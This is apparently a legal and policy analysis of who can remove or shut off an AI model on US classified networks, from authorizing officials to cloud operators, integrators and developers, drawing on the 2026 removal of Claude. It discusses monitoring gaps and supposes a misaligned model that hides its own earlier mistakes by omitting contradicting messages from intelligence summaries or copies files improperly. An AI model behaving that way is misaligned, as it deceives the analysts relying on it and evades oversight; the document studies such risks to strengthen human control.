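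Existing security monitoring would detect some misaligned behavior anyway. If a model copied documents it had no reason to open, the copying would appear in the audit records, and security staff would recognize the pattern from cases involving people. But a model that left inconvenient facts out of its summaries would break no access rule and leave nothing unusual in the logs. Someone would have to compare the summaries with the original messages to find the omissions, and analysts use the tool because they don't have time to read all the messages.

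The guide also states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance results should inform their decisions. This is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, since a security official shouldn't have to judge the quality of a translation. But it also makes it easy for an official to treat strange behavior as someone else's responsibility. The guide leaves it to the Pentagon's AI office and the system owners to set standards for how often to check performance and what minimum level is acceptable. An official can even accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, as long as the reasons are documented.

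Expertise and time are also short. Carroll writes that assessors rarely understand all of the newest commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the authorization rules, and calls the result "compliance theater". The brief also recommends that agencies publish which officials can authorize what, partly to help companies find one with time to review their product. A developer with an urgent warning would have the same difficulty, since it may not know which officials have authorized systems containing its model.

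Carroll looked for data on how long authorizations take, in public sources and inside the government, and found no benchmarks. An official considering revocation therefore can't easily tell a commander how long the unit will wait for a replacement. A former intelligence officer quoted in the brief believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for authorization. The brief argues for faster approvals, so it emphasizes the harm from delay, but an official would hear the same argument from any unit about to lose its model.

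Under the instruction, the official must also coordinate with the commanders and the people who buy the system when a cybersecurity risk affects an operational need. The commanders would know exactly what they would lose without the model, while the official might have only a developer's report about a fault that the Pentagon's own assessors had missed and might struggle to reproduce. Unless the evidence was dramatic, the official would probably keep the model running under tighter conditions while others looked for a replacement.

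## Who above the authorizing official can order removal, and how long does it take?

Even if the authorizing official hesitates, the defense secretary, the Pentagon's chief information officer, the command that defends military networks, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Director of National Intelligence and the President can each order a model removed from some or all classified systems. In February 2026, the President and the defense secretary ordered the removal of Claude. The removal took about seven months, but the Pentagon was looking for a replacement during a war, and nobody was trying to stop the model at once.

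### The senior officials and their reach

Under 44 U.S.C. § 3557, the head of each agency is responsible for protecting the national security systems that the agency operates or controls. The defense secretary also has general authority over the Pentagon under 10 U.S.C. § 113. The secretary can therefore have a model removed from every Army, Navy and Air Force system with one order, even if each system's authorizing official has no objection to it. The order would not bind the Central Intelligence Agency or the Department of Energy, which have their own heads.

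A secretary usually acts through a chief information officer, the executive in charge of an agency's computers and their security. The Pentagon's chief information officer can instruct every part of the department. Each military service also has one, whose power is limited to that service. The Army's policy of taking failed financial systems offline is an example of this power.

In an emergency, the military's network defenders could probably act fastest. The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, known until 2025 as Joint Force Headquarters-DODIN, works under US Cyber Command and directs the defense of the Pentagon's networks. It can order units to patch, isolate or disconnect a system. Disconnecting a system would shut out the model's users, but the model would keep running unless the order also covered the servers. The command's staff mostly look for intruders, so a report that a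 model has the wrong aims would be unfamiliar to them. Their authority is also less clear on JWICS, the Top Secret network that the Defense Intelligence Agency runs.

National Security Directive 42, from 1990, makes the NSA director the National Manager for national security systems across the government, including those outside the Pentagon. In January 2022, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 8 gave the National Manager power to issue binding directives when those systems face a known or suspected information security threat. A directive can require any lawful action on a system, including one run by a contractor, so the director could in principle order every agency to remove a model from its classified systems.

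The memorandum probably still stands, but this is hard to confirm. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda. The White House does not appear to have announced rescinding this one, though a president can change such a document without publishing the change. A misaligned model that corrupts information probably counts as an information security threat, because the legal definition of information security includes protecting information from improper changes.

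The Director of National Intelligence oversees security policy for the intelligence agencies' most sensitive systems. The director could ban a model from all of those systems by changing the rules their authorizing officials apply. However, the 2004 law that created the post preserves the legal responsibilities of department heads, so the director would probably need the defense secretary's cooperation to remove a model from an intelligence system inside the Pentagon.

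The President can direct all of these officials. Anthropic argued in its lawsuit that neither the Constitution nor any statute let Trump tell every agency to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim on narrow grounds, finding that Anthropic had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The court nevertheless barred agencies from carrying out the directive because it was retaliatory.

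| Who gives the order | Main legal source | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | 44 U.S.C. § 3557; for the defense secretary, also 10 U.S.C. § 113 | All systems the agency operates or controls |
| Chief information officer | Authority delegated by the agency head | The same agency, or one military service |
| Cyber Defense Command | Military orders under US Cyber Command | Pentagon networks |
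| NSA director, as National Manager | National Security Directive 42; National Security Memorandum 8, if still in force | National security systems in every agency |
| Director of National Intelligence | 44 U.S.C. § 3553(e); Intelligence Community Directive 503 | Intelligence agencies' sensitive systems |
| President | Article II of the Constitution | All executive agencies |

### Why civilian cybersecurity orders do not apply

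The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can order civilian agencies to fix or remove software. The department used this power in 2017 against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Agencies had to find Kaspersky products on their systems within 30 days, plan their removal within 60, and start removing them within 90.

That order did not cover classified systems. In 44 U.S.C. § 3553, Congress excluded national security systems from these directives, along with other sensitive systems belonging to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The exclusion makes some sense, because a civilian department ordering a classified system off would seldom know what the system was doing.

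But it limits whom a developer can usefully warn. If Anthropic persuaded CISA that a model was dangerous, CISA could order the Treasury to remove it from ordinary office computers. The model would keep running on the Treasury's classified systems until the Treasury's own officials, or one of the authorities in the table, acted.

### The orders to remove Claude

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 2026, Trump told every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months. Hegseth followed with a post on X a little over an hour later. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* explains that the Pentagon got more time because Claude was already built into its military platforms.

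Anthropic was under orders to keep supplying the model for those six months. Hegseth wrote that the company "will continue to provide" its services during the transition, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Anthropic had not threatened to cut the Pentagon off. According to the district court, Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

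The chief information officer turned the posts into instructions in a memo on March 5. The Pentagon's components had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. They also had to take the products off the lists and marketplaces that the department buys from, and write the ban into current and future contracts with defense companies. The 180 days ended on September 1, five days after Trump's six-month period ended.

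The court's account of the memo does not mention any exemptions. The nearest thing to one is the NSA's reported deployment of Mythos in April, a month after the memo. According to press reports at the time, NASA was also deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. But the NSA may not have needed an exemption, because the court had suspended the main orders by then.

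The district court suspended both directives and the supply chain designation on March 26 by issuing a preliminary injunction. The injunction restored the situation as it was before February 27. But it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still lawfully switch to other AI companies. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

A second designation, under another statute, remained in force after the federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The Pentagon could therefore keep replacing Claude during the litigation. The injunction probably mattered more to civilian agencies and contractors, which had no second designation to rely on.

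The district court issued its final ruling against the government on August 27, exactly six months after the directives. The ruling did not change the Pentagon's plans, and a week later a senior official publicly stood by the blacklist (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026). The appeals court sided with the Pentagon on September 25 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

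| Date in 2026 | Days since the directives | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump and Hegseth order removal |
| March 5 | 6 | Chief information officer allows 180 days |
| March 26 | 27 | District court suspends the directives and one designation |
| June 8 | 101 | Press reports that the Pentagon is still testing replacements |
| August 27 | 181 | Six-month transition ends; district court rules for Anthropic |
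| September 1 | 186 | The memo's 180 days end |
| September 10 | 195 | Emil Michael puts the move at about 90% |
| October 5 | 220 | BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

### Whether the Pentagon finished on time

The Pentagon finished about a month late. The memo's deadline had passed nine days before Michael gave the 90% figure on September 10. He told reporters that the Pentagon would complete the move by the end of the month, Vincent reported. It seems to have missed that date too, by a few days. 吳賜山 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, relays the BBC's account that Pentagon officials confirmed the end of use, while several sources said Claude was still in use until early October, including in military operations against Iran.

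Michael did not say what the 90% measured. It could be users, applications or requests. Nobody outside the Pentagon has checked the figure. He also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". If both he and the BBC's sources are right, the last 10% included systems that mattered in a war.

It is also unclear how thorough the removal was. The memo ordered staff to remove the products, but officials have spoken publicly about ending the use of them. A unit can stop using Claude and still have a copy of the weights on a server or in a backup.

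### What slowed the replacement

The slow part was rebuilding the software that depended on Claude. Scientific American quoted a source close to Palantir who said that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". According to 吳賜山, a former defense official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integration is painful.

For example, the engineers who built the application that summarizes intercepted messages would have written instructions that worked well with Claude. The nightly job might require each answer in a certain format, and a database might reject anything else. A new model could be just as capable but label a message "possible threat" where Claude wrote "threat: medium", and the sorting would fail. Engineers would have to find these problems in every application, then check that the fixes had not made the summaries worse.

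The replacements also had to pass tests before they could do operational work. Tech Times reported that the Pentagon was still running those tests on June 8, more than halfway through the six months.

Removal was harder because the Pentagon had no second model ready. Eleven days before the directives, a senior administration official conceded that competing models "are just behind", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in mid-March that even starting to move off the Anthropic products used in Iran operations would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If Stanley was right, that migration started in mid-April at the earliest and took less than six months.

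This was much faster than some users had expected. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported their estimate three weeks after the directives. These users had some reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since Capacity notes that Claude was popular. The Pentagon's leaders had reason to understate it, but a senior defense official had admitted to Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Pentagon ditches Anthropic AI over security risk and OpenAI takes over* (2026). This admission is better evidence that the work was hard, because the same official was threatening Anthropic with consequences for it.

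### How quickly civilian agencies cut Claude off

Civilian agencies took between a few hours and about a week to cut off Anthropic's models. On the day of the directives, the General Services Administration said it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on USAi, a shared AI platform for federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and by the end of that week the Treasury's staff could no longer use Anthropic's models, according to the district court.

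Some of these steps were only pauses. The court found that the evidence did not show that Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, Commerce, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission had made final decisions. Health and Human Services, for example, said it would disable its business version of Claude, then asked staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency can suspend access quickly because it only has to close an account or block a website, and it can reverse either step just as easily.

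Civilian agencies also had less software that depended on Claude. An official who uses the Pentagon's unclassified GenAI.mil platform complained to Vincent that staff can't connect it to their own programs or email. That makes the platform less useful, but it also makes a model on it easy to remove, because removing it doesn't break other software.

Besides closing accounts, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that was using Anthropic's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. It was willing to interrupt projects before it had a replacement, though the court did not identify the projects or say whether any ran on classified systems.

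A contractor partnered with Anthropic switched completely to a competing model in its unclassified work for the Food and Drug Administration, apparently before the March 26 injunction. This is only one contract, but it suggests that the Pentagon's long timetable had more to do with classified systems and the amount of connected software than with language models in general.

### Whether an emergency shut-off would be faster

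An emergency shut-off could be much faster, because the seven months went into keeping the work going with other models. An engineer at the operator can stop a running model in minutes once an official orders it, though no one gave that order for Claude.

CISA can order civilian agencies to shut off software immediately. It did so on December 13, 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a network management tool. Agencies had to disconnect or power down the affected versions at once and report back by noon the next day. CISA didn't wait for them to find a substitute, even though many used the tool to monitor their networks.

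But the military had a strong reason to keep Claude running. Malwarebytes summarizes press reports that US Central Command used it for intelligence assessment and target analysis in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began the day after the directives. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites similar reporting by CBS News. If the model had been turned off that weekend, analysts would have had to do the same work by hand at the start of a war.

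The Pentagon's leaders would have had much more reason to stop Claude at once if they had honestly believed it was falsifying intelligence, so the seven months don't show that they would leave a dangerous model running that long. They called Anthropic a threat to national security, but the district court concluded that this was a pretext for punishing the company's public criticism. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

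A real emergency would probably also strengthen the government's legal position. The court objected, among other things, that officials had penalized Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond, and had shown no urgency that would justify this. Evidence that a model was corrupting intelligence reports would show that urgency.

Stopping one model should disrupt the Pentagon's work less now that Maven users have both ChatGPT and Grok. If one turned out to be misaligned, a unit could move its chat users to the other the same day, provided its system was already approved for both. Automated jobs would take longer to move unless engineers had already built and tested them with the second model. Without that preparation, a commander would have to choose between using the suspect model for those jobs and using none.

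## Can the cloud operator or the integrator pull the plug?

The operator's staff can stop a model in a classified cloud region within minutes, and the integrator's engineers can usually disconnect it from the application they built. But neither company has a general right to do this on its own judgment. An engineer who did it without permission would risk prison and probably lose their security clearance, even if the developer had urged them to act.

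### Who runs a classified cloud region

Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps its Top Secret cloud physically separate from its public cloud. AWS says cleared US citizens provide support around the clock.

The Pentagon's rules for work up to Secret are in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks. Anyone at the cloud operator with access to a Secret system must be a US citizen with at least a Secret clearance, and administrators log in with a hardware token for SIPRNet. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) calls the government customer the "mission owner", who is usually a program manager setting up cloud services for a unit.

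How the government rents the model determines what each side can switch off. Claude reached Amazon's classified regions through Bedrock, a service that lets customers send requests to models from several companies without managing servers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced the Top Secret version, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced the arrival of Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 in a Secret region that November.

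In the public version of Bedrock, Amazon copies each model into accounts that only its own staff control. If the classified version works the same way, Amazon's engineers could shut a model off for everyone or delete its weights, but a customer could only stop its own users and automated jobs from calling it.

A unit or its integrator can instead rent bare virtual machines and install its own copy of a model. The renter's administrators then control everything on those machines, including the weights. The cloud operator's staff could still shut down the underlying hardware, though they might not know which machine held the model.

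Google also sells an air-gapped cloud that runs on equipment in the customer's building, with no network connection to Google. A partner company can operate it, so the engineer with access may not work for Google.

| How the government gets the model | Who can block users | Who can stop the running model | Who can delete the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service, such as Bedrock | Customer, for its own users; operator, for everyone | Operator | Operator |
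| Own copy on rented machines | Customer or integrator | Customer or integrator; operator, by shutting down the hardware | Customer or integrator |
| Air-gapped cloud in a government building | Customer, or whoever runs the equipment | Depends on which of the two arrangements above it uses | Same |

Destroying encryption keys, the usual way to erase data in a cloud, could easily fail to shut off the model. Bedrock customers can hold the keys to their own data, but destroying them would make the analysts' documents unreadable without affecting Amazon's copy of the weights. On a rented machine, a key might protect the stored weights, but destroying it would not stop the copy already running in memory. For much the same reason, when secret data ends up on the wrong system, DISA tells customers to clear the memory of running machines as well as destroy the keys.

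### What the contract and the security rules allow

Amazon's standard public terms let it suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use endangers the service or other people. The Pentagon negotiates its own contracts, and the full terms for the classified regions are not public. Even if they include a similar clause, it would fit this case poorly, because the danger would come from a product Amazon supplies rather than from the customer's use of it.

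Under DISA's rules, the cloud operator must coordinate planned outages with the government customer to limit disruption, and tell the Pentagon's cybersecurity teams when an outage starts and ends. Removing a model might also count as a significant change to the service, which the operator must report to DISA for review. In an emergency, US Cyber Command can send orders through those teams, and the operator must carry them out by the deadline.

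An operator that disagreed with the Pentagon about a model would be in a weak position. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires a contractor to keep working until the dispute is over. The operator also needs a provisional authorization to host Secret work, as Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains, and would not want to give officials a reason to reconsider that authorization.

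The operator's best legal basis for acting quickly is its incident response plan. The plan must set out specific steps for containing or fixing an incident, and DISA reviews it before approving the cloud service. If disabling a model is one of those steps, an engineer who follows the plan has permission.

It is less clear whether misalignment would count as an incident. DISA's glossary defines a cyber incident broadly, as actions over a computer network that have an actual or "potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information. A model that writes false details into a database could meet that definition. But DISA's instructions for the plan focus on people who access systems or data without permission, so a support desk might not realize that it should handle a misbehaving model.

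If the security team decides something is probably an incident, it has one hour to send a first report, even an incomplete one. The operator must also preserve copies of the affected machines it manages, and investigators would want to examine the weights, so there is good reason not to delete them straight away.

The rules for contractors that handle classified information (32 CFR Part 117) and the matching contract clause (FAR 52.204-2) are less useful here. They require the operator to protect secrets and report security problems, but a model can give wrong answers without leaking anything.

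The developer's request does not give the operator permission either, because the developer owns neither the servers nor the government's system. But a credible warning from the developer could trigger the one-hour reporting deadline, and the operator would struggle to explain later why it had told nobody.

### The integrator between two contracts

The integrator can disconnect the model from its application, revoke the application's credentials, or switch to another model. In the earlier example, Army and Air Force analysts would lose access to the model, but the Navy would not.

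If a military customer used Claude for something Anthropic's usage policy forbids, the integrator would face conflicting demands from Anthropic and the Pentagon. It would probably side with the Pentagon, which pays it and can exclude it from future work.

The usage policy is little help with a misaligned model, because it restricts what people do with Claude, and a model can misbehave even when its users follow the policy. The integrator's options would depend on its contract with the Pentagon. If the contract leaves the choice of model to the integrator, it could switch to another model already approved for the system. Otherwise it would need the Pentagon's agreement, although an ordinary support contract might let it pause a faulty feature before getting that agreement.

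Developers also have reason to be careful about what they say to an integrator. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, an Anthropic executive apparently questioned Claude's use in an operation in a comment to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. Emil Michael later cited the comment as one reason Anthropic was a security risk. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Dario Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. A developer with a real warning could reasonably worry that officials would treat it as interference.

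OpenAI may not need the cloud operator or integrator to shut off its model, because it has agreed to place its own engineers inside the military. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contract amendment of February 27 lets them work at combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. That section might cover who can pause the model, or something much more routine. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts. Unless the redacted section gives OpenAI's engineers special authority, they are subject to the same criminal laws as the operator's staff.

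### What an unauthorized shut-off could cost

The computer fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the most direct threat to an engineer who acts alone. *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to send a command to a protected computer and intentionally cause "damage without authorization". Protected computers include those used by or for the government. Damage includes any impairment to the availability of a program, so stopping a model would count even if someone could restart it a minute later.

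An engineer with a valid login can still be convicted on this charge, because the engineer also needs permission to cause the damage. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT manager in Texas who had deleted his employer's files and disabled its backups. Thomas argued that his job gave him full access to the system and sometimes involved deleting things. The court held that nothing in his job permitted this damage.

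Thomas was trying to hurt the company, whereas an engineer who stopped a misaligned model would be trying to prevent harm. A prosecutor might well decline to prosecute the engineer, but the statute has no general exception for good motives. It does exempt authorized protective work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. That exemption could help an engineer acting on the National Security Agency's instructions, but probably not one acting on a developer's.

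The engineer would have a better defense if the operator's management had ordered the shut-off, because the operator may own the server. The statute does not define "authorization", and it is unclear whether the owner of a machine can authorize damage to a government system running on it. If the company itself suspended the service, a contract dispute would be more likely than a prosecution.

Three other statutes could apply, though prosecutors do not appear to have used any of them against someone for stopping an AI model.

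| Statute | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A), computer damage | Impairing a program or system by sending a command | Intent to cause the damage | 10 years for a first offense affecting a national defense computer; up to life if it recklessly causes a death |
| § 1362, government communications | Interfering with a government or military communications system | Willful or malicious | 10 years |
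| § 2155, defense sabotage | Injuring or destroying national-defense material, premises or utilities | Intent to obstruct national defense | 20 years; up to life if someone dies |
| § 2153, wartime sabotage | Injuring or destroying war material, premises or utilities during war or a declared national emergency | Intent to obstruct defense, or reason to believe the act may do so | 30 years |

A federal appeals court called the language of the communications statute in the U.S. Code "expansive" in *United States v. Turpin*, a 1995 decision available on FindLaw. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Destruction Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, says prosecutors must prove willful or malicious intent. It advises them to argue that the defendant need not have known the system was a protected one. SIPRNet is clearly a military communications system, but a model running on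 it may not be part of that system. The charge would fit better if stopping the model delayed messages on their way to a unit.

The sabotage statutes apply to injury or destruction, so someone who deletes the weights is at greater legal risk than someone who only stops the model. The peacetime statute, *Destruction of national-defense materials, national-defense premises, or national-defense utilities*, also requires intent to harm or obstruct the national defense. An engineer who wanted to protect an operation from false intelligence would have a strong argument that they lacked that intent.

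The wartime version in the U.S. Code is more dangerous because it requires only "reason to believe" that the act may obstruct the defense effort. Almost anyone who deletes a military tool during a war has reason to believe that. The US has also had declared national emergencies in force for decades, mostly to support sanctions, and it is unclear whether one of those would trigger the statute.

All four statutes also cover conspiracy, so a developer's employee who talked an engineer into an unauthorized shut-off could face charges. Asking the operator to find an official who can approve a shut-off carries much less risk.

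Even without being prosecuted, the engineer could lose their clearance, which they need to work in a classified region. The government's guidelines for clearance decisions list unauthorized denial of access to a computer system as a security concern, and they require officials to resolve doubts against the employee. The operator must report adverse information about its cleared staff, so it would have to report the incident. Courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions.

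### A warning in the middle of the night

Suppose a developer's researchers are testing their own copy of a model at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and discover that it hides its earlier mistakes by leaving any message that contradicts them out of its summaries. The cloud operator hosts the model for classified customers, so the researchers phone its support desk and ask it to stop the model everywhere. The Army's nightly job is already running, and analysts will read the summaries at 6 a.m.

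The operator's duty manager first has to check who is calling, because a foreign intelligence service could pose as the developer to get a US military tool switched off. The manager should hang up and call the developer back on a number already on file. The manager also can't discuss classified customers on an ordinary phone line, and may not even be able to confirm that the Army uses the model.

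Once the call is verified, the manager can open an incident, preserve the logs, and alert the Army program and the Pentagon's cybersecurity teams by secure phone or SIPRNet email. An engineer can log in and prepare to stop the model, but should wait for an official's order before doing so unless the contract or the incident plan covers this situation.

The Army's own administrator can probably act sooner. An authorization allows a unit to use a system but doesn't normally require it to, so the administrator could pause the nightly job and block the analysts' access without waiting for the authorizing official. If a commander had ordered the job to run, the administrator would have to wake the commander. The integrator's on-call engineer could pause the job instead, if the support contract covers this kind of fault. Either could also add a warning to the summaries already written, which would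 help the analysts at 6 a.m. even if the model kept running.

None of this would protect the Navy, whose administrator would need a separate call. The Cyber Defense Command, which has people on duty at night, could deal with both services at once by ordering the operator to cut off the model for all Pentagon users.

The operator would have more freedom to act if the model were copying files to places they did not belong. That would look like an ordinary intrusion, and an incident plan would normally let the engineer isolate the machine immediately, before anyone knew whether a hacker or the model was responsible. The operator can therefore respond faster to a model that copies files improperly than to one that quietly falsifies intelligence, even though falsified intelligence might do more harm.

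If nobody with authority had answered by 5 a.m. and the engineer stopped the model anyway, the engineer could plead necessity. Federal courts rarely accept that defense, and they expect the defendant to have had no reasonable legal alternative. An engineer who still had other duty officers to call would struggle to show that.

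## Can the developer end the license and make the government remove the model?

Under ordinary procurement law, the developer probably cannot end the license and make the government remove the model. A developer that finds its model misaligned has no general right to end the license for that reason. Even if the license does end, courts usually award the developer money rather than order the government to stop using the model. The developer's remaining influence is mostly commercial. The developer can let a license run out, decline new work, or offer a better model if the government removes the old one. This assumes the developer has not negotiated a special right to shut the model off.

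### Who has a contract with whom

The developer often contracts with an integrator rather than with the agency that uses its model. For example, Emil Michael's memo, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, referred to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

A company generally can't enforce a contract without a direct contractual relationship, which lawyers call privity. The Contract Disputes Act, a 1978 statute that governs most disputes over federal contracts, lets contractors, but not subcontractors, bring claims against the government. If Anthropic sold Claude through Palantir, it would have to persuade Palantir to bring the claim on its behalf, and Palantir would have little reason to start a dispute with an important customer.

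The software company Avue Technologies has tried to get around this. It sold subscriptions to the Food and Drug Administration through a reseller, Carahsoft, and claimed that the agency had broken the terms of Avue's license. An appeals board dismissed the case because Avue was not a party to a contract with the government. In 2024, the federal appeals court that hears government contract cases revived it, finding that Avue's argument that it had a contract was serious enough to hear. The court did not decide whether the argument was correct.

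The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges software purchases for much of the government, has standard terms that might help a company like Avue. GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2026) makes a vendor's license part of a contract between "the commercial supplier and the U.S. Government". It is unclear whether "commercial supplier" means the company that made the software or the reseller.

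Selling through an integrator also lets the developer negotiate whatever termination rights the integrator will accept, because the contract between them is private. The government's disputes rules don't apply to that contract unless the integrator copies them into it. Integrators have good reason to do so, because a supplier that stopped work could leave them unable to fulfill their own contracts with the Pentagon.

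### Whether the developer may stop performing

The government can end a commercial contract much more easily than the vendor can. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, lets the government terminate for cause or for its own convenience. The standard terms give the vendor no matching right.

An ordinary software license often lets the vendor cancel if the customer breaks the terms. But when an agency buys through GSA, the vendor "shall not unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend any rights granted to the Government", except as the contract allows. If the vendor thinks the agency has broken the license, it has to file a claim and keep performing in the meantime. In a 2016 Federal Register proposal, GSA listed termination clauses among the common license terms that conflict with federal law. In its 2018 final rule, GSA confirmed that its own terms take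 precedence over the vendor's license.

Many Pentagon purchases don't go through GSA, but the general disputes clause for federal contracts has a similar effect. Agencies are using interim text for this clause until the government finishes rewriting its purchasing rules. The interim text, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Part 33* (2025), requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" with its work until the two sides have resolved any claim "arising under the contract".

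The words "arising under" may leave a gap. A claim arises under a contract if another clause provides the remedy, such as a price increase when the government orders extra work. Otherwise, the claim only "relates to" the contract. If the Pentagon used Claude for something the usage policy forbids, and no other clause provided a remedy, Anthropic could argue that its claim only related to the contract, so it was free to stop work after such a serious breach.

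The most important contracts may not have that gap. A stricter version of the clause, Alternate I, covers both kinds of claim. A Pentagon rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *233.215 Contract clauses* (2026), requires Alternate I when the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, decides that continued performance is vital to national security. An officer could easily decide that about a model that helps analyze intelligence in wartime.

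The gap may also disappear from ordinary contracts. In June 2026, the council that writes the purchasing rules proposed extending the duty to both kinds of claim (Hogan Lovells, *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*, 2026). The rewrite was unfinished in late September, when the law firm Wiley expected one more set of proposals before the end of the year (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026).

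Google's software labeled objects in drone footage for Project Maven, an earlier stage of the Pentagon's Maven program. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project, but Trope argues in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that Google probably had no right to do so. If the standard Pentagon rules applied, stopping work would probably have put Google in breach of contract, even if it had a valid claim against the Pentagon. This is an inference from the usual rules, because the contract isn't public.

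These rules mostly apply when a vendor accuses the government of wrongdoing. A developer with a misaligned model usually can't make that accusation, because the Pentagon may have paid on time and followed the usage policy but received a faulty product. If anyone has broken the contract, it is more likely the developer, since a model that invents details in intelligence summaries may not meet the contract's requirements. The developer could therefore have an excellent reason to want the model removed but no legal ground for ending the license.

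The developer would also achieve little by stopping work, because the existing copy would keep running. The government could terminate the contract for cause and try to recover the extra cost of buying a replacement. Officials could also record the refusal in the developer's past-performance file. Trope explains that other officials consult this file before awarding new contracts.

The claims process is far too slow for an emergency. The contractor first submits a written claim to the contracting officer, who has 60 days to decide a claim worth more than $100,000 or set a later date. The Army's nightly job from the earlier example would run 60 times before that first deadline. If the officer denies the claim, the contractor has 90 days to appeal to a board or 12 months to sue in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. The contractor must obey the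 officer's decision while the appeal or lawsuit is pending. The two sides can agree to mediation instead, which might be faster, but neither can force the other into it.

### What was different about Anthropic's 2025 agreement

Anthropic did have one direct agreement with the Pentagon, awarded in July 2025. It was what Anthropic described as a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement worth up to $200 million. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) explains that such an agreement is legally binding but exempt from some of the rules for traditional contracts. The Pentagon uses these agreements partly to attract technology companies that don't want to follow all of those rules.

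The standard disputes clause therefore doesn't apply automatically, and neither does the Contract Disputes Act, which covers procurement contracts. The Pentagon and the developer can write their own disputes procedure, including a duty to keep working during a dispute. If they leave that duty out, general contract law would probably let the developer stop work after a serious breach by the Pentagon. A fault in the developer's own model would not count as a breach by the Pentagon. A lawsuit over the agreement would probably go to the Court of Federal Claims, although courts have had few chances to rule on disputes of this kind.

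This agreement may never have covered the copies of Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025, four months before the agreement. The agreement was for developing prototypes. The Pentagon's award notice, reproduced by the contracts database HigherGov, lists initial funding of just under $2 million and an estimated completion date of July 2026, a year earlier than Anthropic's description suggests.

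The Pentagon reportedly used Claude until early October 2026. If the agreement ended in July, the integrators' and cloud operators' contracts probably covered the model after that. If no contract did, the Pentagon would have used it without a license for more than two months.

Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar prototype agreements. The Intercept reported that all four include an "information sharing" provision under which the companies help inform the Pentagon's AI strategy. The provision gives the developers regular contact with officials but no control over a deployed model.

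### Whether a court can order the government to stop

If the Army kept using the model after the license had clearly expired, the developer would have a strong argument that the Army had no right to do so. Under a purchasing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), the government has "only those rights specified in the license" when it buys commercial software. But it would be hard to find a court that would order the Army to stop.

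Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, people can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it. The Tucker Act (28 U.S.C. § 1491) allows contract suits in the Court of Federal Claims. The court mainly awards money, but once a contracting officer has made a decision, it can also rule on some other disputes, including those over rights in intangible property. It could therefore declare that a license had ended. Pentagon lawyers would probably take such a ruling seriously, but it would not be an order to delete the weights.

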